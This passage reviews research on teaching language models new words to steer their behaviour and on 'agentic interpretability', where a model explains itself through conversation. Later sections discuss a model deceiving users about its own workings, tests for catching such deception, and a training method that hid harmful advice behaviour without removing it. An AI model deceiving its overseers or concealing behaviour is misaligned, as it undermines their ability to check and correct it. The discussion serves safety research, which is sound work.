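Some of the synonyms probably reflect the starting point more than what the model learned. The researchers initialized the new word for frequent use of "like" with the embedding of "single". Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", and none of those tested closed more than 5% of the gap. Starting the same concept from several unrelated words would help to separate the effect of the starting word from what the model learned.

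Hewitt also notes in his post that nobody knows when models can describe what they have learned. Success in describing flattery or short answers does not show that a model could describe a concept for which people have no words.

In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained three new words together, one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers to which Gemini gave a higher probability than a reference answer. The last property is hard to define by describing the text. The word for it produced the property in 67% of responses, compared with 28% when the researchers instead put five examples in the prompt. For short answers, the examples worked better, succeeding in 92% of responses compared with 74% for the new word. New words may therefore be most useful when a short description or a few examples cannot convey the concept.

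### Replications and extensions

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), Park, Ramamurthi and Terry repeated the method at Columbia University on another model, Mistral 7B. Their new word for short answers cut the average length from 303 words to 53, about the same as the 55 words they got with the plain English instruction they had used to create the data. Their word for answers suited to children raised the average rating from 3.0 to 6.1 out of 10, while plain English raised it to 6.9. When they used both new words in one request, the rating fell to 4.1.

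Combining words is therefore less reliable than the comparison with ordinary language suggests. Hewitt and colleagues had a similar difficulty. When they asked for two concepts at once, their basic words closed 52% of the gap on average, and words trained with more varied sentences closed 76%. Berthon and colleagues had more success with words for skills. They could combine separately trained words after training each one on examples that mixed the new skill with others the model already had.

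A word can also control a model's behaviour even when the model can't recognize the concept the word stands for. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) found that words trained only through requests for "a … answer" usually failed tests of meaning, such as identifying which of two texts showed more of the concept, while words trained on questions about the concept generally passed. Control over behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a shared vocabulary, and researchers should also test whether the model can recognize the concept in text.

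To make models safer, Africa and Holmes trained them on examples of harmful advice labelled with a new word, then removed the word so that users could not type it. On several tasks this made the harmful behaviour much harder to trigger than an ordinary English label did. The behaviour returned when they restored the word, so the method had hidden the behaviour rather than removed it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same limitation for a related method.

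### Agentic interpretability

In June 2025, Kim and Nanda published their only joint paper, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025). They and their colleagues proposed that a language model should act like a teacher. Over a long conversation, the model would work out what the user knows and misunderstands, and offer explanations without waiting for the right question. The user would in turn form a better picture of how the model behaves.

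Kim and colleagues contrast interpretability through conversation with inspective interpretability, which examines a model's internals. A conversation adapts to each person, unlike a saliency map or circuit diagram, which is the same for every reader. They imagine a language model with AlphaZero's knowledge teaching a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term plans. It could introduce a new word for an unfamiliar strategy, set puzzles and adjust them to the player's mistakes. The grandmasters in the earlier study saw AlphaZero's moves but could not ask about them. The paper is a proposal with hypothetical examples, so it does not show that such a tutor would work.

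Some related systems let users inspect a model through conversation. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) is a chat assistant that chooses an interpretability tool for each question, runs it on a model and explains the result. Its answers can draw on measurements as well as on a model's account of itself, but a language model writes the explanation and could misstate the result.

### How could anyone test it?

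The user's questions help determine the explanation, so two people can receive different explanations from the same system. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". It makes experiments hard to repeat and good results hard to attribute to the method, the user or chance. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises the same problem and adds that a fluent explanation may not reflect the calculation that produced an answer.

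Kim and colleagues suggest testing an explanation by what the user can do afterwards. If it conveys what the model rates as a good response, the user should be able to predict how the model will rate new ones. If nobody can check the concept directly, researchers can measure performance on a task, such as whether a chess player's rating improves. When the aim is to improve the model, they can test whether the user's new understanding helps make the model behave as intended. These tests follow the approach Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended in 2017.

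Experiments with people are expensive, so Kim and colleagues propose using language models as simulated users during development. The results could be misleading if the simulated user shares concepts with the model it is studying. For example, the word "lack" shortened answers from both Gemma and Gemini, which people would not expect. An explanation might similarly make sense to a simulated user but confuse a person. Researchers would need to check that results with simulated users predict results with people.

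### Can a model explain itself honestly?

A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. Kim and colleagues accept this and compare models to native speakers, who can form correct sentences but often cannot state the rules. They hope that a person and a model could find the reasons together, with the person proposing cases and the model showing what it would do. This is more convincing than relying on the model's explanation, because each answer is behaviour that the person can check.

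When the researchers announced the proposal online, a reader asked how a model would get an accurate picture of itself. Kim's team pointed to cognitive science research on how people understand one another. That research may help a model teach, but it does not explain how the model would learn about its own workings.

A model could also deceive the user deliberately. Kim and colleagues say that agentic interpretability may then be the wrong tool, and that inspecting a model's internals is better suited to high-stakes safety work. They also suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers change a model's activations or disable connections while asking it to explain the effects. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers can see. But an honest model that does not understand itself would also contradict the evidence, so a contradiction alone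 would not prove deception.

Another risk is that teaching models to track what people know and misunderstand could make them better at deceiving people. Nanda acknowledged this when the paper came out and was hesitant to recommend such techniques as standard practice without better protection against deception. He expected companies to develop something similar anyway, and wanted research on how it would affect models' ability and tendency to deceive.

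Another reader questioned the hope that better understanding would stop people from gradually losing control to AI, since people might understand what is happening and still hand over decisions because competition rewards it. The reply was that explanations could at least make it easier to keep people involved, though they wouldn't solve the whole problem.

Nanda said the ideas were mainly Kim's and that he had largely helped with wording and framing. He found them interesting, partly because asking a model about its behaviour is a simple method that researchers should try first. But he did not plan to work on agentic interpretability himself and would keep looking for reliable ways to interpret models that might be deceptive.
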